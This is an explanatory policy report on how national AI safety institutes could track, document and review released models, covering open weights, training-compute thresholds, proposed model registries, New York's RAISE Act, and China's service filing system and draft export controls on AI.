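# How a National AI Safety Institute Could Track, Document and Review Released AI Models

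## What a safety institute is and what it means to release a model

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on the risks it finds. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have since set up their own. Most of these institutes cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but they employ people who know how to test models and can use classified information, for example about weapons, that private testers cannot get.

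The AI models in this report are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training process adjusts these numbers, often over weeks or months, until the program predicts its training data well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. From the start, ministers included models that anyone can download in its scope. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, told the institute to focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime rather than bias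 and freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but that is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test for.

The American institute has been renamed twice. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (US Department of Commerce, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

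That last change was mostly in wording. The tasks on the web page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match, almost word for word, those in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 renaming. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, assess foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and help industry write voluntary standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, so it is unclear how much of this work it can now do.

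Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the American institute founded in November 2024. The network develops common testing methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

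### Testing without the power to forbid

AP makes a useful comparison with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the results with the public and then prescribes national standards. A safety institute can usually do only the equivalent of the crash test. The European Commission, by contrast, is a full regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, fine the developer and order the model off the market.

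The British founding paper says the institute "is not a regulator", has no responsibility for release decisions, and does not intend its tests to certify any system as safe. The UK government gave both political and technical reasons for these limits. The technical reason is that a test may fail to find the limit of what a model can do, or fail to show that its safeguards work. Ministers promised stronger protections in October 2026, but in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers.

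A government can still forbid a model. In June 2026 the US government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Lutnick lifted the ban, and describes CAISI as having been on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions that summer.

An institute without legal powers also depends on others to give it access to models and to act on its test results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration for a time kept testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new American models, and that the British institute resumed testing them only in October 2026. An institute doesn't need anyone to grant it access to models that anyone can download, but getting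 someone to act on the results is harder.

### The parts of a model

Releasing a model means letting people outside its developer use it, either through a service or by downloading it. The developer can share or withhold at least five things separately, so the terms "open" and "closed" are misleading when they suggest a single choice.

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
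| Weights | The numbers the model learns in training | Run the model in private, train it further, compress it, merge it with another model, strip out its safeguards |
| Inference code | The software that loads the weights and produces answers | Run the model as its developer intended; for common designs, free general software does the same job |
| Training code | The software and settings that produced the weights | Repeat or adapt the training method, given data and computing power |
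| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Look for private, copyrighted or hazardous material; train a different model on it |
| Documentation | A record of how the developer built and tested the model, and of its known limits | Judge whether the model suits a purpose; repeat the developer's tests |

Weights get most of the attention because they hold the result of the most expensive step, training. Anyone who has them can use or alter the model without repeating that step. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and modify, and avoids "open-source" for most of them. Many developers who call their models open-source withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or find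 out what it learned from.

Someone who receives a model's code and data without its weights must still pay to train the model. That expense is real protection when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, but very little when a university laboratory could afford it.

Developers combine these parts in many ways. In the most closed releases, the developer runs the model on computers it controls and the public uses it through a website or an app. Programmers may get an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's examples, while the altered copy stays on the developer's servers. A more open release lets approved applicants download the model, and a still more open one lets anyone download it who accepts a licence. The most open releases include weights, code, data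 and documentation together, as the Allen Institute for AI has done with its OLMo language models.

These steps differ in how much control the developer gives up. While the weights stay on machines the developer controls, it can log requests, ban a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Once other people have the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

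A model's weights are stored as files. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the common precision of two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer who regrets a release can delete the download page, but not the copies people have already made, and each copy works as well as the original. Restricting who can download the weights may not stop them from spreading. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network.

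The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos could work because Anthropic had kept the models' weights private. If it had published them, the government could still have punished the company or outlawed use of the models, but no one could have shut them down.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this behaviour depends on the same adjustable weights as everything else the model does, so further training can remove it. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and in which standard tests often missed the damage. Licences are a weak substitute. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

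A model is also hard to judge on the day it is released. The model file stays the same, but people keep finding better ways to fine-tune it, prompt it and connect it to other software. A test at publication therefore shows some of what the model can do, but cannot show the most that people will ever get it to do.

Permanence also has benefits. A researcher who downloads a model can repeat an experiment years later, and no company can revoke a user's access. An institute can also test an open-weight model without asking permission, so the American restriction that barred British testers from new closed models did not affect models already free to download.

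### Three tasks, and the decisions they serve

The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time and staff to first settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. It was about testing, but it applies equally to everything else a government might collect about released models.

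Finding and tracking models means knowing which ones exist, who made them, where people can get them and what others have built from them. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. No institute can test them all, but a good list would help an institute decide which few to test and whom to warn when a test finds a fault. Helping with the second decision is harder, because a derivative model (one made by further training, merging or compressing an existing model) can inherit the fault but have a different name.

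Standardising documentation means getting developers to record the same facts in the same form. A hospital or ministry could use this record to decide whether a model suits its purpose, and a tester could use it to choose what to probe and to check whether two sets of results are comparable. A working group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations is drawing up templates for describing datasets, models and tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Some details are better withheld, though. The Canadian institute favours as much transparency as possible about evaluations but would hold back the details of dangerous test questions and of successful attacks on safeguards, the AI Security Institute reports.

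Reviewing a release means judging the danger of making a model, or part of it, available. A review before publication can inform the decision to publish, delay, restrict access or withhold. Once an open-weight model has been published, it is too late for that decision, but a review can still help government departments decide whether to use the model, help defenders decide what to prepare for, and give the next developer a reason to hesitate.

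A reviewer most needs to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. This is easy to get wrong. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the web edition of the same report, compares two models. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, whose updated version of May 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The report concludes that one company can withhold capabilities for safety reasons while another releases them openly.

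The worry is reasonable, but the comparison does not establish that R1 was as dangerous. General benchmarks do not measure how much a model can help with weapons, and the authors concede that the two measures do not match. Somebody would have to test both models on the dangerous tasks. The authors want safety institutes to lead this work by setting risk thresholds and publishing their test methods. They recommend the British institute's "safety case", a structured argument that links a precise claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. They would then allow more openness as the evidence of safety grows.

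The benefits of open-weight models are also poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy, so they had to reason from older estimates for open-source software and open science.

### Training compute as a first filter

With so many candidates, a government wants a cheap way to sort them before anyone runs a test. Most rules that do this use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model the usual estimate is

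training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The six comes from counting the work per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, close to the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B of 2024:

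6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63 times the 10²³ threshold, a little under two-thirds of 10²⁵, and about a sixteenth of 10²⁶. EU rules use the lower two thresholds, and President Biden used the highest in a 2023 executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. If the developer had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, it would have exceeded 10²⁵ with no increase in parameters.

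The formula uses a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but outsiders know the number of tokens only if the developer discloses it. An institute that wants to sort undocumented models by compute therefore has to guess the token count.

In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the formula should count only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above a 10²⁵ threshold.

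Even a correct figure measures only the compute used to train a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues treat size as an imperfect proxy because much larger models are often, but not reliably, more capable. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model abilities that came from compute counted only in the large model's total. Models also become more capable when they are given extra time to think before answering, and the formula doesn't count this.

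Specialised models are the hardest case for a compute threshold. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences may use far less compute than a chatbot and still do things in biology that the chatbot cannot. Small models are also easier to spread and hide. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, where no company can see what the user asks it.

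## Proposals for a national registry of advanced models

A national registry would require developers of large models to report their training compute, which a government needs to know if it sorts models by that measure. It would also give officials a contact for each model. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed such a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece.

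One proposal for a national registry was a response to officials knowing only what companies chose to disclose. Developers would register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4's level. They would confidentially describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the weights or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. In the United States, the office could sit in the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce, which later housed the American safety institute.

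Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly all developers who registered to be harmless. They argued that registration would still help, because officials could look more closely at anyone who avoided it. To do that, officials would need to find the unregistered models, and the only method the proposal offered was checks by customers.

### Which models developers would have to register

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield was a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the design develops the Carnegie proposal and is not independent support for it. As an example of where to draw the line, a developer would register any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

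- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- Its developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (100 trillion).
- It has at least 10¹² active parameters (a trillion), counting only those it uses for a typical token.
- It took at least 10²³ FLOP to train and either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or has demonstrably made harmful work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyber-attacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

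McKernon and colleagues chose these numbers to leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and to catch the generation after it.

The limits on tokens and parameters add less than they seem to. By the usual formula, a model with a trillion active parameters reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, so the parameter limit matters only for models trained on fewer tokens. The token limit matters only for models with fewer than about 167 billion active parameters. It would catch a fairly compact model trained for unusually long, which is useful because compact models are cheaper to run and easier to spread.

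Developers would register a model before the public could use it through a service or download it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline but rejected it for now, because developers abandon many models before release and cannot report final compute or test results while training continues. They accept that an unreleased model can also do harm, for example if someone steals its weights. However, the design sets no minimum interval between registration and release, so a developer could register an open-weight model in the morning and publish it in the afternoon, leaving officials no time to object.

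Developers could group related versions of a model into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20%, measured by parameters, compute, data or tests of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. Read literally, this rule would let a developer double a family's maximum compute over five releases, each using 15% more than the last, without submitting a full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this.

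A version released more than two years after the original registration would have to start a new family, because by then better training methods could make a model of the same size far more capable. Developers would also check all their entries twice a year. These rules cover a developer's own versions, but McKernon and colleagues do not settle who should register a derivative that someone else makes from published weights.

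Critics of registries worry about the burden on small developers. Supporters mainly reply that small developers cannot afford to train a model above the threshold, which is true of 10²⁶ FLOP but not of 10²³. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP then costs about $140 million, but training with 10²³ costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. The lower threshold would therefore cover academic groups that build specialised biological models. McKernon and colleagues would reduce the work by requiring mostly information that developers already have, but a laboratory with no security or compliance staff would still find the forms harder to complete than Google would.

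### A sample entry

The table below is a sample registry entry for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, using the main fields of the McKernon design. The facts come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the model's download page.

| Field | Entry for DeepSeek-V3 | Can an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek, Hangzhou, China | Partly: the name is public, but an emergency contact is not |
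| Release and status | December 2024; available to download | Yes |
| Openness | Public weights and inference code; private training code and data; a licence that allows commercial use | Yes |
| Parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | Yes, from the model files |
| Amount of training data | 14.8 trillion tokens for the main training stage | Only by trusting DeepSeek |
| Type of training data | Text, with extra mathematics and code; no statement on biological sequences or chemical toxicity | Partly |
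| Training compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | An estimate only, from the parameters and tokens above |
| Architecture | A 61-layer mixture-of-experts model | Yes |
| Hardware | 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips | Only by trusting DeepSeek |
| Security | No public account of how DeepSeek guards its data and unreleased weights | No |
| Developer's evaluations | Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding; none for help with weapons or cyber-attacks | Partly: unpublished results are out of reach |
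| Purpose | General work with text and code | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | No public account of the safety measures DeepSeek tracks or what triggers a response | No |

DeepSeek disclosed more than many developers do. An outsider can estimate the compute from either the token count or the hours the chips ran, but both figures come from DeepSeek. The estimate in the table leaves out later training stages, which DeepSeek says took only about 4% of the chip time. The registry would require a compute figure accurate to within 10% and a token count accurate to within 5%, and officials would need access to the developer's records to check either.

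DeepSeek-V3 also shows that training compute can be a poor indicator of capability. Its training used about a thirtieth of the compute that would trigger registration, and it is well below the limits for tokens and active parameters. Yet DeepSeek reported scores comparable to GPT-4o's, which OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4. The Carnegie threshold would probably have covered the model if officials had applied its capability test, but the three general limits in the more detailed design would not.

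The remaining route is the rule for high-risk fields. DeepSeek-V3 is above 10²³ FLOP, so its developer would have to register it if someone demonstrated that it made cyber-attacks, for example, easier for beginners. But developers would only have to share the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a company that wanted to stay off the register would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recognise in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose safety tests may similarly deter some developers from testing rigorously. A safety institute could help by running its own tests on open-weight models below the threshold.

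McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds go out of date, citing estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with between an eighth and a sixth of the compute. They propose to keep revising the thresholds and to replace them with capability tests when good ones exist. This is easier if the agency can change the threshold without a new law.

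### Who could see an entry

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything in the registry secret. The public could check whether a developer had registered a model, but only approved officials could read the details. This would protect trade secrets and keep test results from people who might use them to misuse a model. McKernon and colleagues also see less public scrutiny as an advantage because the registry would be quicker to set up. This is a weak reason, since scrutiny is also how outsiders would catch false entries.

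A government database can leak. In 2015 hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, as McKernon and colleagues note. To limit the damage from a breach, McKernon and colleagues would not collect the locations of data centres, the exact design of a model or the sources of its training data. But the evaluation results they say a registry could request include successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Those details could be more useful to an attacker than anything the proposal excludes, especially for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. The registry could hold a summary and leave the working details with the institute's testers.

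Kolt and colleagues propose a more selective scheme that would share different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models, including planned training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. In biology, for example, only the government would get the list of biological data used in training. All recipients would learn whether tests showed that the model helps more with dangerous work than existing methods do, which is the marginal risk a reviewer needs to know about.

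Developers would have to contribute information to receive it. This would give them a reason to join, because a company could learn about a newly discovered danger from a rival's report before meeting it in its own model. Companies might still fear embarrassment, lawsuits or being the only one to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from reports that go to other companies and protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part. Developers could also pay a deposit, refunded in stages as they report in good faith.

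These incentives suit companies that already spend heavily on safety. A developer that does little safety testing has less to share and may have little interest in what the others have. Removing names will often fail to hide who wrote a report, because only a few companies build the largest models and, as the authors admit, the tests in a report can reveal its source. The authors also find their categories hard to separate, because a new method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Hadfield was again a co-author, so this scheme is not fully independent of the registry proposals either.

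### How to make developers register

The McKernon design relies mainly on customers to enforce registration. A business that used a qualifying model would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as a bank must check who its customers are, or risk a fine. Developers who failed to register could also have to pay a share of their annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues would focus enforcement on businesses, such as phone makers and search engines, and see little point in prosecuting ordinary users.

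This gives a foreign company that wants American business customers a good reason to register. The incentive is weaker if the company gives its model away. Suppose a Chinese developer published the weights of a qualifying model and ignored the American registry. An American cloud company could not lawfully offer the model, and could not complete the entry itself because it would not know the training data or the security measures. The rule would in effect ban business use of the model, while private users and criminals kept running their copies. A government could soften this by letting the cloud company file an entry with the unknown fields left blank.

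An anonymous publisher could not register, because the design requires registrants to be legally recognised entities. This matters little for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, since few people can spend $140 million on computing unnoticed. It matters more for small specialised models and for derivatives, whose users may not know which original model theirs is based on.

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry itself so that officials build expertise. Kolt and colleagues say such an agency needs good information security, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act on what it learns. A typical safety institute has the technical skill but not the legal authority. It makes more sense for a regulator to collect the entries and impose fines, and for the institute to use the entries to decide what to test.

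### Whether other registries are a good guide

McKernon and colleagues argue that AI has unusually little registration for an important industry. Their comparison with food is fair. Companies that handle food for American consumers must give the Food and Drug Administration their name, address, contact details and types of food. The agency then knows whom to contact when something goes wrong, and a model registry could serve the same purpose.

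The comparison with dangerous materials is weaker. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, lists the organisations that hold them, records who has access and sends inspectors. A model registry would list developers, but once a developer published a model's weights, thousands of people could hold working copies that inspectors would not see.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Weight is a crude measure of a chemical's danger, as compute is of a model's, but compute becomes cruder over time because the same amount will train more capable models, while a chemical's toxicity stays the same. Companies registering under REACH must also supply toxicity data, which laboratories know how to produce. McKernon and colleagues would not require any standard test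 for models because, they concede, nobody can yet test a model's safety with comparable confidence.

Some of McKernon and colleagues' other examples strengthen the objection that a registry would turn into a licensing system. They cite pesticides and nuclear plants to show that registration can come early, but in the United States both need government approval, not just registration. They say their registry would impose no safety standards and is not a first step towards excessive regulation, but they list licences, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could later support.

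The Carnegie proposal by Hadfield and colleagues is closer to a licence than they suggest. It would remove a model from the register if its developer's disclosures were inadequate or deceptive, and would make it illegal to use an unregistered model. Officials could therefore ban a model without judging whether it was dangerous. This power is narrower than licensing, but a later government could widen it by adding conditions for registration. A legislature that wanted only information could require the office to accept every complete entry and punish false ones with fines alone.

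### What governments have enacted

China has a filing system for public AI services, and the EU requires developers to notify it of the largest models. The closest American federal rule to a registry was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

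According to McKernon and colleagues, no model had reached the higher threshold by September 2024. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports were too frequent to be worth the work. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement before anyone could tell whether such reports were useful.

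New York has since gone further than the federal government. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act registers companies rather than models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register. This revenue threshold addresses the objection about small developers more firmly than the McKernon design does. The act also exempts qualifying academic research at accredited New York colleges.

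A registered company files a disclosure statement that includes its identity and contact details, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the company must renew the statement at least every other year and pay fees to the state. Details of each model go in a separate transparency report, which the developer publishes before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add information about their risk assessments.

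RAISE covers the use of models inside a company before release, a danger that the McKernon design leaves for later. Large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. All developers of qualifying models must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for incident reports, and a similar Illinois law adds independent audits.

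New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme, and the state has budgeted $10.4 million for it, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act a week after the portal opened. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson would not tell reporters how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

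A national safety institute could compile a list of the largest models from the transparency reports, but the list would have large gaps. DeepSeek-V3 used too little compute to appear on it. If the act applied to the developer of a larger open-weight model, that developer would have to publish a report, but it would not have to register if it earned less than $500 million a year, however many people downloaded the weights.

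## China's filing system and its proposed export limits

China registers AI services, whereas New York registers companies and the American registry proposals would register models. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot or image generator in mainland China has generally had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also oversees online censorship. In October 2026, two ministries proposed controls on exporting advanced AI technology, including model weights.

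### How a service gets onto the list

The filing duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. A provider must file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot. Companies that use generative AI only internally are exempt, as are laboratories that offer nothing to the mainland public.

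The provider first assesses its own service. It then sends the CAC's provincial office the assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions it used. Provincial officials review the file and pass it to Beijing for a decision. If a company's product only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company can complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

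China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a technical document of February 2024, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on it. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs:

- At least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of a random sample.
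- At least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.
- A manual check of at least 4,000 random items of training data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

The questions that a model should answer stop a provider from passing by refusing everything political.

Most of the 31 risks concern what the model writes. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and later groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. TC260 also told providers to watch for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. A service can therefore pass without anyone measuring the abilities that most concern the British and American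 institutes.

The CAC publishes only a small part of what it receives. Its list gives the name of the model or service, the company, the province and the filing date, but not parameters, training compute or test results. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. It has kept adding entries, so the current total will be well above 346. The total is also a poor count of Chinese models, because one company can file several services.

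### Publishing weights without a service

The 2023 measures, as worded, do not require a filing just for publishing weights. The duty to file falls on those who provide a service to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through an API counts as a service, but the measures do not mention files that people download and run themselves. A Chinese university could put a model on Hugging Face, offer no public service, and never appear on the CAC's list.

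The gap is smaller for the best-known developers, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chatbots in China, which they must file. Anyone who builds a public chatbot there from downloaded weights must file it too. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers who build on another developer's model to choose one on file with the authorities, so a developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open weights has a commercial reason to file.

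Even then, officials review the service as the company runs it, with keyword filters that people who download the weights do not get. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that developers also train some political restraint into the weights, so downloaded copies include it. Further training can remove this restraint.

### The draft export catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

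Large models are among the technologies that would need a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the requirement would apply to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations. The ranking could be for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

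The developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture designs, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and methods for training or running the model faster.

No Chinese model would currently meet the compute condition. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Four Chinese models exceed the parameter limit. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, as its name indicates. By the usual formula for training compute, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, nearly twelve times the number DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3.

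The Chinese limit counts total parameters, while McKernon and colleagues would count only active ones, which would put the Qwen model far below their limit of a trillion. Total parameters are a better guide to which Chinese models are the most advanced, but a developer can choose the number and, as ChinaTalk notes, could stop just short of two trillion. The limit may also eventually cover many more models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

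The top-ten condition has an advantage over both numbers because it keeps up with progress without anyone revising it. But it is very loose, since the ministries have not named the rankings that count, and different rankings often disagree. A small, popular model could need a licence because of its volume of use, and another model could need one because it ranked among the world's safest. A developer also has to decide before release whether it needs a licence, but most public rankings appear after release. The developer could get round this by offering the model as a hosted service first and seeing where it ranks.

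A separate part of the draft covers training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that it would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", the next category down. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. This test would not apply if the data were lawfully public. It would also not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three conditions were met: the data did not substantially improve core research abilities in its field, the developer took security measures, and the model did not reproduce the data.

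The law firm and ChinaTalk both treat size and data as separate tests. Their accounts of the draft are more detailed and more reliable than the one in The Straits Times, which describes the size limit as applying to models trained on important data. If that were right, a developer could freely export a model of any size as long as it wasn't trained on such data.

### Kimi K3 as an example

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which exceeds the size limit. It would probably meet the top-ten condition too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model led a widely watched ranking for building web pages and apps, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It falls short on compute, but a model needs to meet only one of the conditions.

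Even so, Moonshot would not need a licence for Kimi K3 itself, because the draft excludes technology that is already public, but the rules would matter for its successors. According to the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters (2026), which the news site IT之家 reprinted in full, the treatment of a restricted model would depend on how a company supplies it.

| What Moonshot might do with a new model of the same size | Proposed treatment |
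|---|---|
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Licence, granted automatically |
| Run the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Give the weights to a foreign customer to run privately | Licence |
| Let foreigners use it through an API, website or app | No licence |
| Put a lightweight version on phones or laptops abroad | No licence |

Under the draft, releasing a model's weights to everyone would get an automatic licence, while a private deal with one known customer might not. This makes more sense if, besides preventing misuse, the ministries want to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology that is not yet public, while keeping the influence that open models bring. ChinaTalk identifies protecting intellectual property and protecting state security as motives behind the draft, and notes that Xi Jinping has described them as connected.

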